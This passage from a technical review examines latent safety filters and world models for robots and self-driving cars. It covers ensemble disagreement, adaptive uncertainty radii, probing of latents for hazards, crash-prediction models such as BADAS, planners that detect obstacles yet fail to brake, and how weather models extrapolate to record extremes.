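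Their explanation is that the dynamics model pulls rollouts towards latents that were common in training. The predicted rewards were also too high on average. A model trained on safe driving might similarly drift from a dangerous situation towards an ordinary, safe one, with little disagreement in the ensemble.

Berger and colleagues tested only one family of world models, but it includes UNISafe's. They found disagreement informative over single steps, which helps a filter that receives a new image at every step. However, UNISafe learns its safety values from rollouts of up to 30 steps, so the drift could still make those values too optimistic.

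In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) describe a simpler failure. They put a slippery zone in a simulated car's path, and the zone made the car travel 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The disagreement among UNISafe's networks hardly changed and stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. The networks had all learned from the same recordings, in which the same actions moved the car more slowly, so they all made the same wrong prediction.

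### Adjusting caution to observed errors

Cao and Bansal instead measure how wrong the world model's latest prediction was. When a new image arrives, they compare its latent z with the latent ẑ that the dynamics model had predicted:

e = ‖z − ẑ‖

The filter keeps a list of the model's prediction errors and uses them to set a radius around the next predicted latent. It searches within that radius for the latent with the lowest safety value and uses that value to decide whether to intervene. When the model is accurate, the radius is small and the filter interferes little, but a run of bad predictions makes it more cautious.

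To choose the radius, they update a target miss rate α after each step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α* − mₜ)

Here mₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius (a miss) and 0 otherwise. The desired miss rate α* is 0.2 and the step size λ is 0.05, so the first radius covers about 80% of past errors. After a miss, α falls from 0.20 to 0.16, and the next radius covers about 84%. If the error was within the radius, α rises to 0.21 instead. A cap on the radius, calibrated on separate recordings, stops the search from straying too far from plausible latents.

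When the car entered the slippery zone, its prediction error rose sharply and the filter steered it away from the obstacle in time. Cao and Bansal also had a real robot arm use a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, and they replayed 120 recorded throws with each of four filters. When they delayed the camera images by ten steps, about two-thirds of a second, their filter rescued about twice as many failing throws as the next best filter.

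Cao and Bansal's theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but the limit is loose. With the settings for their simulated arm, the error can exceed the radius in up to 47% of the steps in a 100-step run. Even this limit holds only with 95% probability, for runs that resemble the calibration recordings. The theorem doesn't limit the number of accidents, and Cao and Bansal say that their method has no formal safety guarantee.

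Also, the filter can respond only after a prediction has gone wrong. On a slippery road, several predictions may fail before a crash, but when a child runs out from behind a van, there may not be time for even one to fail before the collision.

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses the problem before an error occurs. In its example, a robot slides a fried egg off a spatula but cannot tell how much oil is underneath. A filter that averages over the possible outcomes can approve a risky movement. The paper's method, LUCID, instead trains a second network to choose the worst plausible next latent and computes the safety value against it. Calibration on held-out recordings sets the range of plausible outcomes.

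In tests on a simulated car whose steering reversed at random, the standard filter classified 13% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 4.6% for LUCID. LUCID also reduced driving failures from 11.4% to 3.8%, and failures on a real robot arm from 44% to 13%. But the recordings determine which outcomes count as plausible, so if they contain close calls but no collisions, the worst plausible outcome may be another close call.

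### When a safe and an unsafe state share a latent

All of these filters work only if the danger affects the latent. In the earlier example of the leaning robot, the latent left out the lean, and the dynamics model made no prediction errors while the robot fell over. Cao and Bansal's filter would have had no error to respond to, and the members of an ensemble trained on those latents could have agreed perfectly.

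*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) examines what a filter can do when a safe and an unsafe state share a latent. The filter must either accept an action that is dangerous in one state or refuse an action that is safe in the other.

Two recordings almost never produce exactly the same latent, so Mootz and colleagues group similar latents and actions into cells. They call an action a hazard if it leads to a failure that the backup action can't prevent. The overlap is the share of safe examples that lie in a cell containing at least one hazard. In this invented example, there are 100 safe examples and ten hazards:

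| Cell | Safe examples | Hazards | Decision needed to accept no hazard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50 | 0 | Accept |
| B | 30 | 2 | Refuse |
| C | 15 | 1 | Refuse |
| D | 5 | 7 | Refuse |

A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no hazards must refuse cells B, C and D, and with them 30 + 15 + 5 = 50 safe examples. The overlap is therefore 50%. A filter that refuses only those three cells refuses no other safe examples, so 50 is the minimum.

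The same proof works for any number of cells. If cell j contains aⱼ safe examples and bⱼ hazards, the overlap is

D₀ = (sum of aⱼ over cells with bⱼ ≥ 1) / (sum of all aⱼ)

The overlap depends on the size of the cells. It would be 100% with a single cell and zero with a separate cell for every example. The overlap is therefore useful for comparing latents divided in the same way, but it doesn't give the error rate of a real filter, which can make different decisions within a cell.

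### Calibrating on hazards

Mootz and colleagues also use conformal calibration, but they calibrate on hazards instead of ordinary recordings, which limits missed dangers instead of false alarms. A classifier gives each action a danger score, and the filter refuses actions that score at or above a threshold. They took 598 held-out hazards and set the threshold at the 11th lowest score. A new hazard of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 599 positions in the ranking, so the chance that it scores below the threshold is at most 11/599, or 1.8%, which is within their chosen limit of δ = 2%.

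The guarantee holds for any latent and even for a poor classifier, though a poor one will usually refuse more safe actions. However, it requires at least 1/δ − 1 recorded hazards, or 49 for a 2% limit. At one pedestrian death per 17 million hours, ordinary driving would take more than 800 million hours to supply 49, so developers would have to use simulations, staged events or less serious incidents. The guarantee would then apply only to real hazards that resemble those.

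The limit is also an average over all hazards, so a filter can satisfy it while missing many hazards of one kind. It doesn't cover a whole journey either. If a planner proposed 50 hazards, the filter could accept about one of them on average.

### Three places to use the safety labels

The experiment took place in a simulated maze, where a planner pushed a ball towards a goal. In each episode, a block stood at a random place in the maze. The encoders received two camera images along with the ball's position and velocity, so only the images showed the block. An action was a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking that followed. Mootz and colleagues recorded 3,000 episodes of random actions, of which 16.8% were hazards, and compared three existing designs:

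- A classifier reads the planner's latent, which comes from a world model trained without safety labels.
- The world model learns to predict the safety labels during its own training, and the classifier reads the resulting latent.
- A separate encoder learns from the safety labels alone, and the planner keeps its original world model.

They also created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. A filter separated a pair if it accepted the action in the safe scene and rejected it in the hazardous one.

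| Measure | Planner's latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate safety encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Scene pairs separated | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The planner's latent had practically no information about the block, although the block was visible in the images. The planner's filter still met the 2% limit overall because most hazards involved walls, but it accepted 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block. Mootz and colleagues had trained this world model on their own data with Toso and colleagues' method, which includes recovering actions from latents. Pushing the ball doesn't move the block, so the result fits the earlier finding that this kind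 of training can produce latents that omit obstacles the actions don't affect.

With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without any filter. Contacts with the block fell from 11% of episodes to 1%, and contacts with walls from 37% to 6%.

The scene pairs are better evidence of missing information than the share of safe actions refused. A filter given the exact positions of the ball and the block still refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than the filter with the separate encoder, so refusals must also depend on how easily the classifier can use the information. Mootz and colleagues tested only one environment and one world model, so joint training may work better elsewhere.

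The separate encoder can't recover what the sensor missed, such as the temperature of the wax that Kim and colleagues filmed with an ordinary camera. It also needs labelled hazards. The planner's latent can leave out the block, but another latent then has to represent it, and ordinary data contain few examples for training that latent.

### What caution costs

Treating every unfamiliar situation as dangerous can keep a machine from finishing its task. With the second block-stacking policy, UNISafe reduced failures from 44% to 15% but increased unfinished attempts from 4% to 28%, so safe successes rose only from 52% to 57%. In Cao and Bansal's simulated arm task, UNISafe had the fewest failures when conditions changed, but the robot often stalled because UNISafe kept classifying its situation as unfamiliar. In the maze, the filter on the planner's latent stopped the ball short of the goal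 in 61% of episodes where the goal was reachable.

An unfinished attempt is usually better than an accident, but dangerous moments are much rarer on the road than in these experiments. Suppose a filter checks a car ten times a second and wrongly flags one safe moment in 1,000. It would raise 36 false alarms an hour, or about 600,000 per crash at the older estimate of one crash per 500,000 miles. Braking hard each time would be unpleasant for passengers and dangerous for the traffic behind. Slowing down slightly would be less disruptive but would also prevent fewer accidents.

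### Whether the backup action is safe

A filter also needs a safe backup action. Mootz and colleagues call a state recoverable if the backup action can bring the machine to a lasting safe state without a failure on the way. In the maze, the backup action is to brake until the ball stops. After the first step of a successful braking sequence, the remaining steps still lead to a safe stop, so braking from a recoverable state leads to another recoverable state. As long as the filter has kept the ball in recoverable states, it can safely reject any action and brake instead. Mootz and colleagues checked 2,500 braking sequences, and in all of them the ball stopped and had no later contact.

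Most latent safety filters learn their backup policy inside the same world model that they use to detect danger, so an error in the model can both delay detection and make the backup action unsafe. In the wax experiment, the camera-only filter often intervened with an action that left the pan on the heat. Seo and colleagues add a rule that stops the robot and calls for a person if the ensemble also disagrees about the backup action. Stopping may be reasonable for a robot arm at a table, but a car can't always stop safely in fast traffic.

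Even when stopping is the right response, the car has to start braking early enough. A car travelling at 13 m/s that decelerates at 7 m/s² needs about 12 metres to stop, so it can brake in time for a pedestrian 40 metres ahead. On ice, where it might decelerate at only 1 m/s², it needs about 85 metres. If the latent doesn't represent the ice, the filter will still treat braking as a safe backup at 40 metres.

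## Whether the danger is missing from the latent or only hard to read

When a self-driving car drives toward a pedestrian it should have avoided, its world model's latent may lack information about the pedestrian, or may contain it in a form that the rest of the system doesn't use. If the information is there, a few hundred labeled examples may be enough to train a better classifier, but otherwise developers have to change the encoder and retrain every component that uses its latents.

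The case for broad pretraining depends on the latent containing information about the danger. If the argument about objectives and sensors is right, that information will often be missing. A latent safety filter can work without identifying the danger, but only if the danger changes the latent in some way. The argument about survivorship bias could be right whether the danger is missing from the latent or only hard to read, because the bias can distort a predicted future even when the latent describes the present perfectly.

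Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi (2026), in *ContactGuard*, give an example of the easier repair. They froze a general image encoder and a dynamics model trained on unlabelled robot recordings, then trained a linear probe to judge from the predicted latent whether a grasp would fail. About 250 labelled grasps per task were enough for an AUC of 0.90 to 0.97. The AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random failure a higher score than a random success, so guessing yields 0.5. The same kind of probe scored only 0.83 to 0.86 on the current latent, so the dynamics model had made the coming failure easier to read. But nearly half of the test grasps failed, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare events.

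### What a probe can prove

A probe that beats chance shows only that the latents contain something that varies with the label, which need not be the danger itself. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (*Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, 2026) tested Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model that produces written reasoning and a planned path from camera images. They built pairs of simulated scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle blocked the lane. A linear probe distinguished the blocked scenes from the clear ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998.

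A probe trained on one simulator's images failed on another's. After retraining on the new images, it was better at distinguishing a vehicle from an empty road than a stopped vehicle from a moving one. A high score on the first simulator may therefore mean only that the latents represent the presence of a vehicle, not whether the car is about to hit it.

Matched comparisons can expose such shortcuts. *Beyond Behaviour* (2026) describes internal signals in robot models that rose as danger approached, but controlling for object motion and changes in appearance cut the difference to about a third. In *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested a danger score based on how well an image matches captions, which can depend on caption wording or camera viewpoint. They compared images from just before a contact with contact-free images of similar geometry. Replacing the score with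 a constant gave a lower estimated rate of catastrophes, so better driving by a system that uses such a score doesn't prove that the score detects hazards.

A failed linear probe is even harder to interpret. Suppose one number in the latent is −1 for a pedestrian on the left kerb and +1 for one on the right, and another is −1 for walking left and +1 for walking right.

| Kerb | Walking | Product of the two numbers | Heading for the road? |
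| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left (−1) | Right (+1) | −1 | Yes |
| Left (−1) | Left (−1) | +1 | No |
| Right (+1) | Left (−1) | −1 | Yes |
| Right (+1) | Right (+1) | +1 | No |

A linear probe fails because no weighted sum of the two numbers separates the dangerous cases from the safe ones, but multiplying the numbers classifies every case correctly.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, produced this kind of failure deliberately in a simulated pole-balancing task. When they scrambled the true state with a reversible nonlinear function, linear probes did poorly, but nonlinear probes still recovered the state perfectly. When they instead left the state unscrambled and added errors to the dynamics, control of the pole got worse, but both kinds of probe were still perfect, because a probe on the present latent can't detect a fault in the dynamics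 model.

Their tests of trained models also show why the choice of probe target matters. For positions, probe error was usually 0–7% of the error with shuffled targets, but for velocities it was 3–22%. Models trained on images did worse on velocity than models that received the true state. A driving latent with the same weakness could give a planner a pedestrian's position but not their speed.

Results also depend on which layer the probe reads. Zhou (2026), in *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation*, fine-tuned a video model on dashcam clips and then probed its layers. Probes were best at telling whether something ahead was approaching or receding about a third of the way through the network, with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.84 at the last layer. For the collision label, the AUC rose from 0.69 at the first layer to 0.81 at the last. Probing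 only the last layer would therefore underestimate how much the network had encoded about the motion.

Cercola and colleagues compared two probes on the same frozen features, using simulated sites that were not used to train the probes. One probe used summary statistics over the whole image and found 55% of the hazards. The other used attention, which can give more weight to the part of the image that contains the obstacle, and found 81%. A researcher who tried only the first probe might have wrongly concluded that the encoder had missed nearly half of the hazards.

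Making the probe more powerful creates a different problem. A large enough network can learn to predict collisions from raw pixels, so its success on a latent may be due more to the probe than to the encoder. "Hard to read" is therefore a matter of degree, measured by how much computation and how many labels the probe needs. To show that the information is absent, researchers need pairs of scenes that differ only in the danger and produce nearly the same latent. The scene pairs in the maze experiment showed this for the planner's latent.

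### V-JEPA 2 before and after fine-tuning

*BADAS* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of V-JEPA 2 on real collisions. The BADAS system predicts from dashcam video whether the filming car is about to crash. It was developed by Nexar, a dashcam company that sells it. The public version was trained on about 1,500 videos, half of them dangerous. Near misses that required an emergency manoeuvre also count as dangerous, so the system learns to recognize danger rather than to predict whether it will end in a crash.

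The researchers measure performance by average precision. Suppose a model ranks six clips from most to least dangerous, and the first, second and fourth really are dangerous. Precision at a given rank is the share of clips up to that rank that are dangerous. It is 1/1 at the first dangerous clip, 2/2 at the second and 3/4 at the third. Average precision is the mean of these three values, 0.92. A random ranking scores about the share of dangerous clips in the set. In Nexar's main test set, 672 of 1,344 clips are dangerous, so a random ranking would score about 0.5. In ordinary driving, where almost every clip is safe, it would score close to zero.

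Goldshmidt and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on V-JEPA 2's latents, first with the encoder frozen and then with fine-tuning.

| Classifier | Frozen encoder | Fine-tuned encoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear layer | 0.707 | 0.928 |
| Attentive probe and linear layer | 0.782 | 0.929 |
| Attentive probe and small network | 0.771 | 0.939 |

The paper does not identify the test clips for this comparison, but the scores are consistent with about half of them being dangerous. If random guessing scores 0.5, the best frozen version gets a little over halfway from there to a perfect ranking, and the best fine-tuned version gets nearly 90% of the way. The frozen latents clearly contain some information about danger. The rest of the gap has at least three possible explanations.

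One possibility is that the frozen encoder discards necessary information, such as how quickly a distant car is closing in. Fine-tuning could restore it because the encoder can learn to extract it from the original video. The large improvement from fine-tuning shows that the video contains this information, but not that the frozen latents did.

Alternatively, the latents may contain the information in a form that these classifiers can't use. The attentive probe learns which patches of the video to emphasize and raised the score from 0.707 to 0.782, so the linear layer had missed something. Adding a small network brought no further gain, which might suggest little was left to find. But the attentive probe takes weighted averages of patches and has no separate step for comparing one moment with another. In Punzo and colleagues' physics test, a probe that could make such comparisons did far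 better than a linear one, and the same might be true for collisions.

The third explanation is that dashcam footage differs from the video the encoder was trained on. Windscreen reflections, night scenes and an unusual camera position could all make the encoder's latents less informative than for typical internet video. If so, training on more unlabelled dashcam video might solve the problem without any collision labels. Researchers could test this by continuing V-JEPA 2's pretraining on such video, freezing the encoder again and repeating the comparison.

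The results are evidence against the strongest version of the pretraining view, in which a simple probe on a frozen encoder is enough. They fit a weaker version well, since fine-tuning produced a good detector from probably a modest number of labelled videos. But fine-tuning a world model's encoder changes its latents. A dynamics model trained to predict the old latents may not work with the new ones, in which case developers would have to retrain it or keep a separate encoder for danger.

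### Pedestrians, cyclists and animals

Even after fine-tuning, BADAS detected some kinds of danger better than others. Goldshmidt and colleagues report that the public version's recall was highest for collisions with other cars, modestly lower for trucks and buses, notably lower for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and sharply lower for animals. They attribute this to the absence of such cases from the training data.

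*Beyond the Beep* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2026), a later report from Nexar, gives figures for two larger versions. Nexar trained BADAS-1.0 on 40,000 labelled videos and, after searching its recordings for rare cases, trained BADAS-2.0 on 178,500. The table shows the share of events that each version flagged before they happened.

| Event involves | BADAS-1.0 | BADAS-2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
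| Pedestrian | 94.9% | 93.7% |
| Cyclist | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Motorcyclist | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| Infrastructure, such as a pole | 68.8% | 90.6% |
| Animal | 66.1% | 78.9% |
| All ten test groups | 85.5% | 91.3% |

The larger versions do well on pedestrians and cyclists, which suggests that the public version's weakness there was not a permanent limit of the encoder. This evidence is tentative because the test clips and alarm thresholds also changed.

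The animal results show why it is hard to infer from missed alarms that the latent lacks information. BADAS-1.0 gave no early warning in about a third of the animal cases, yet its AUC for animals was 0.948. The latent may have represented most of the animals while the model's scores were too low to trigger an alarm. The model may also have detected some collisions only after they happened, since each test clip continues for three seconds after the event. And some animals run into the road too suddenly for any latent to represent the danger in time, which Goldshmidt and colleagues give as one reason for the remaining misses.

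### Pretraining on unlabelled drives

The 2026 report also contains the best evidence that unlabelled driving video can help a model learn about collisions. Meta had released V-JEPA 2 only in sizes too large to run in a car, so Nexar used V-JEPA's training method to pretrain a 22-million-parameter network from scratch on 2.25 million unlabelled dashcam videos. Nexar then trained the network on labelled collisions and compared it with an identical network that had not been pretrained.

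| Training | Average precision | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collision labels only | 0.693 | 35.5% |
| Pretraining, then collision labels | 0.974 | 20.6% |
| Pretraining, then labels and imitation of the large model | 0.984 | 9.1% |

Goldshmidt and colleagues call the first result near-random, but that seems too harsh. They do not report what share of the test clips were dangerous, so the chance level is unknown. But whatever that share was, the network's F1 score of 0.629 and its false positive rate imply a recall of at least 46%, so it flagged dangerous clips at a higher rate than safe ones.

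The improvement from 0.693 to 0.974 is still very large. If the unlabelled videos were mostly uneventful, the network learned much from ordinary driving that helped it recognize collisions. This weakens the idea that ordinary data contain almost nothing useful about danger. But both networks were trained on labelled collisions, which could have changed the encoder. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether pretraining alone produced latents that represented danger, or only a better starting point for learning to represent it.

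The small network had no version pretrained on general video, so the comparison doesn't test the unfamiliar-footage explanation either. In a separate test, the small dashcam-pretrained model's attention peaked inside a region that people had marked as dangerous in 69.8% of clips, compared with 52.4% for the large model that started from V-JEPA 2 and 11.5% by chance. Dashcam pretraining may have directed the small model's attention towards the relevant parts of the road, but the two models also differed in size and in how they learned from the labels. The large model was still slightly better at predicting collisions.

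### When the model registers an obstacle and drives on

Sometimes the information is present and easy to read, but the part of the system that chooses actions doesn't respond to it. In Cercola and colleagues' tests, the probe detected the obstacle almost perfectly, yet in every scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 metres away, Alpamayo 1.5 planned a path into it. On recordings of real driving, removing the car's recent speed from the input changed the planned forward motion about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did.

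The path generator could brake. When the researchers steered it with the obstacle's exact position, without changing any weights, the share of plans that hit the obstacle fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. The remaining collisions at these sites were all at 8 metres, where there was sometimes too little room to stop. When they instead used the attention-based reader to estimate the position from the model's own features, the share at new sites fell from 65.0% to 11.7%. This is good evidence that the features contained enough information to prevent most of these collisions, at least in that simulator.

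In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) edited pedestrians and stationary cars into real scenes and found that six driving models reacted weakly to them. Two of the six were world-action models, which are the closest to world models because they build on video generators. Showing these two models a pedestrian crossing their path raised their share of safe plans by at most 0.22 percentage points, even with two seconds' notice.

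They then retrained only the action head of another model, ReCogDrive, and kept its image-and-language network frozen. The training included scenes with an object beside the path, so that the model couldn't learn to brake for every edited image. The safety gain from seeing an object rose from 0.5 to 41.4 percentage points, and from 0.1 to 28.1 for animals, which the training had not included. The frozen features must therefore have contained much of the information the model needed about a blocked path. However, the objects were easy to see, and a standard detector found them in 99.3% of the images, so a child about to run out from behind a van would be a harder test.

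*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about two planners that turn camera images into a path. It tests them in simulations where another vehicle is stationary ahead, approaching head-on or coming from the side. One planner, DiffusionDrive, had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions, so the paper attributes those collisions to planning.

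A vehicle counted as detected in that figure if the planner's recall for it was at least 50% at distances of 5 to 35 metres. Raising this threshold from 30% to 70% lowered the figure only from 97.8% to 89.3%. But by the same definition, DiffusionDrive also detected the vehicle in about 92% of the runs that ended safely, so detection can't explain why some runs ended in a crash. Detection also means only that the planner registered a vehicle. The planner may still have misjudged the vehicle's speed or failed to represent that it was about to cross the car's path.

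The retraining experiment is stronger evidence. Seyam and colleagues generated 50 dangerous scenes for each planner by searching for manoeuvres by another vehicle that would make that planner crash. They paired each scene with a safe escape path, mixed the scenes with ordinary driving and retrained only the planning layers. For comparison, they tried 50 scenes from other sources. The table shows the collision rates in simulation after retraining.

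| Added scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Scripted obstacles and oncoming vehicles | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Scenes aimed at the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Scenes aimed at this planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

With perception frozen, training on the targeted scenes roughly halved both planners' collision rates, so the existing features must have been good enough to avoid about half of the collisions. The remaining collisions may have been unavoidable, or caused by missing information or by planning faults that training on 50 scenes did not fix. None of the generated scenes included pedestrians or cyclists, so the result may not extend to them.

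### Theories of imbalance

Earlier theory gives reasons to expect both kinds of failure, though most of it concerns image classifiers rather than world models. In 2021, Cong Fang and colleagues analysed a simplified classifier trained on far more examples of some classes than others. As the imbalance grows, the classifier's weight vectors for the rare classes move closer together until they coincide, and it can no longer tell those classes apart. Fang and colleagues called this minority collapse. Such a classifier might still separate crashes from normal driving but confuse hitting a cyclist with hitting a barrier. The theory assumes training with labels, so it applies more naturally to the classifier that reads a latent than to an encoder trained without labels.

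A different problem is that several popular methods for training self-supervised encoders favor latents that divide the data into clusters of similar size, as Mahmoud Assran and colleagues showed in 2022. This works well on collections with equal numbers of each kind of object. On uneven collections, it can make the encoder favor features that split the data evenly over those that identify a rare category. V-JEPA 2's objective has no explicit term that favors evenly sized clusters. LeWorldModel's SIGReg pushes latents towards a fixed overall distribution, so it may be more vulnerable, but that would need testing.

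More encouragingly, Hong Liu and colleagues found in 2021 that imbalance harmed self-supervised pretraining less than it harmed training with labels. They argued that training with labels mainly produces features that separate the common classes, while self-supervised training also produces features that are useful for rare ones. For example, an encoder might learn how people's legs move from thousands of safe crossings and use this to represent someone stepping in front of a car. However, the imbalance in their experiments was far milder than the one-in-a-million ratios in driving.

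Training the encoder on an additional task may force it to keep information about a danger. *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations* (2025) gives a theoretical analysis of JEPAs that learn such a task alongside prediction, and concludes that the task determines which information the latent must preserve. Predicting the time until contact, for example, might make an encoder keep details that matter in a crash. But if the training data contain hardly any contacts, the encoder could still do well on average without those details.

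Theodoridis and colleagues measured how further training on mostly ordinary driving affected ReCogDrive at speeds below 20 km/h. Over three stages of training, its score on a standard driving benchmark rose from 84.1 to 86.5 and then 90.8, while the safety gain from seeing a stationary car in its path fell from 10.4 percentage points to 4.9 and then 3.3. The action head also changed between the first two stages, which may account for part of the first drop. The successful retraining on edited scenes began from the second stage and left the image-and-language network frozen, so the model at that stage still had much of the information it needed to brake, even though its reactions had already weakened.

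## Whether models extend to harms they have not seen

When Theodoridis and colleagues retrained a driving model on edited scenes with objects in its path, it also got much better at reacting to animals, which the retraining had not included. No developer can record or stage every possible accident, so it matters how far this kind of extension goes. A model might have to extend what it has learned in three ways:

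- **To greater severity.** A model trained on low-speed bumps has to predict a crash at 60 miles an hour.
- **To a new place or setting.** A model trained on crashes in one country has to predict them in another, or inside a warehouse.
- **To a new kind of harm.** A model trained on collisions has to predict that somebody will be burned.

A model may succeed at one of these and fail at the others. Weather forecasting provides the cleanest controlled test of severity and place, because researchers have decades of evenly recorded data and can choose which storms to train a model on.

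### Removing the strongest storms from a weather model

FourCastNet, one of the first learned weather models, works much like the dynamics models described earlier, except that it takes no action as input. It receives 20 variables describing the atmosphere around the globe and predicts their values six hours later. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input gives a rollout of several days. It was trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

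Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether FourCastNet could learn about the strongest tropical cyclones from weaker ones. They measured a storm's strength by its lowest air pressure, which is lower in stronger storms. From the data for 1979 to 2015, they removed every global snapshot with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 storms and a quarter of the data. As a control, they made another training set of the same size by removing snapshots at random while keeping the strong storms. Two further sets each left out strong storms in only one ocean basin.

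They trained five models on each set, starting from different random weights, for 25 in all. They tested the models on the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5 in ERA5, with a pressure below 970 hPa. Each model forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states.

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
| --- | --- |
| Everything | Fairly accurate, but consistently too weak |
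| A quarter removed at random, strong storms kept | Much the same |
| Strong storms removed worldwide | Median pressure barely drops below 980 hPa |
| Strong storms removed from the western Pacific | Well below 970 hPa for many storms in that basin |
| Strong storms removed from the North Atlantic | Well below 970 hPa for many storms in that basin |

In 2023, for example, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles an hour within a day. Almost all forecasts from models trained on strong storms had Lee reaching Category 5. All 255 forecasts from models trained without them had Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days. Anyone relying on those forecasts would have prepared for a Category 3 storm.

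The models did no better when the forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in their training data. They predicted that it would weaken towards the strengths found in that data. Berger and colleagues saw something similar in simulated robots, where rollouts drifted towards latents that were common in training.

None of this showed up in the average scores, as we would expect from the earlier arithmetic on average error. The models trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on global weather, tropical weather, Category 1 and 2 storms, and the paths of Category 5 storms.

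### Why storms in another ocean helped

Removing strong storms from a single basin reduced performance much less. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, the models trained without any strong storms from that basin did about as well as those trained on the full dataset. In an article about the result, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that FourCastNet had learned the structure of these storms and not just where they occur. They had not expected this, because the inputs implicitly reveal the location.

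The training data still included strong storms from outside the tropics, where pressures below 988 hPa are common, but these didn't help. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, whereas storms at higher latitudes draw it mainly from temperature contrasts, so pressure and wind are related differently in the two. A model needed training examples in which equally low pressures arose from a similar process.

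In 2024, Dubai had about twice as much rain as the regional maximum in the training data, and two newer models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast it up to eight days ahead. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) call this translocation in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, because the models had probably learned from similar rainfall in other parts of the world.

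One might still hope that a model which forecasts strong storms well has learned the physics behind them. Sun and colleagues checked this with the gradient-wind balance, which tropical cyclones approximately obey above the lowest layer of air:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

The left side is the inward pull of low pressure, where g is gravity and Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure at distance r from the centre. The right side combines the outward push on air circling at speed V with the effect of the Earth's rotation, f. ERA5's storms satisfied the equation, but FourCastNet's forecasts violated it within about 200 kilometres of the centre, whether or not the model had trained on strong storms. A model can therefore predict how strong a storm will get even when its forecast violates one of the main physical relationships within the storm.

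### Newer models and the dispute over records

FourCastNet is old for this field, and its failure may not apply to every later model. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested three later models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, on weather that broke the records in their training data. There were 162,751 heat records on land in 2020 alone, counting each grid cell and time separately. The learned models were mostly more accurate than the leading physics-based forecast across all weather, but less accurate on records at nearly every forecast length. They also underestimated heat records by more when the old record was broken by a wider margin, as if their predictions had a soft cap.

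Two papers from October 2026 dispute that this shows an inability to extrapolate. The three models each produce a single forecast, and training on squared error makes that forecast an average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a day's high is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40, 42 or 44°C, and the record is 41°C. The best forecast by squared error is the average, 40°C. On days that break the record, the high averages 43°C, so the forecast is on average 3 degrees too low. It is 2 degrees too low when the high is 42°C and 4 degrees too low when the high is 44°C. The error grows with the margin above the record even though the forecast is the correct average for all days.

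Zhang and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They also picked cases where the forecast, rather than the actual weather, exceeded the record, and the physics-based model still did better. A forecast of the correct average should not be biased on cases picked that way, so selection doesn't seem to be the whole explanation.

A better comparison uses models that produce many possible forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two of these with the European physics-based ensemble on heat in 2022. It counts how often a record temperature was higher than every forecast in an ensemble.

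| Forecasting system | Heat records above every forecast |
| --- | --- |
| Physics-based ensemble | 39–45% |
| Physics-based ensemble, statistically corrected | 9–16% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% |

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four learned ensembles and found that their advantage grew for heat but shrank for wind as the threshold moved further beyond the record. Wessel and colleagues found that the physics-based ensemble predicted too few heat records, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted too many of the most extreme ones. The two papers used different datasets as the truth, which may explain the difference.

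These results clearly weaken the claim that learned weather models fail on records in general. But all three papers define a record separately for each location and month, and a record January temperature in Sweden may be ordinary in Spain. The tests therefore mostly measure whether models can extend what they learned in one place to another, which FourCastNet also did with some success. Some of the records may not have been new to the models. Wessel and colleagues took their records from 1979 to 2017, whereas the version of WeatherNext 2 that Van Velthoven and colleagues tested had trained on data up to 2021.

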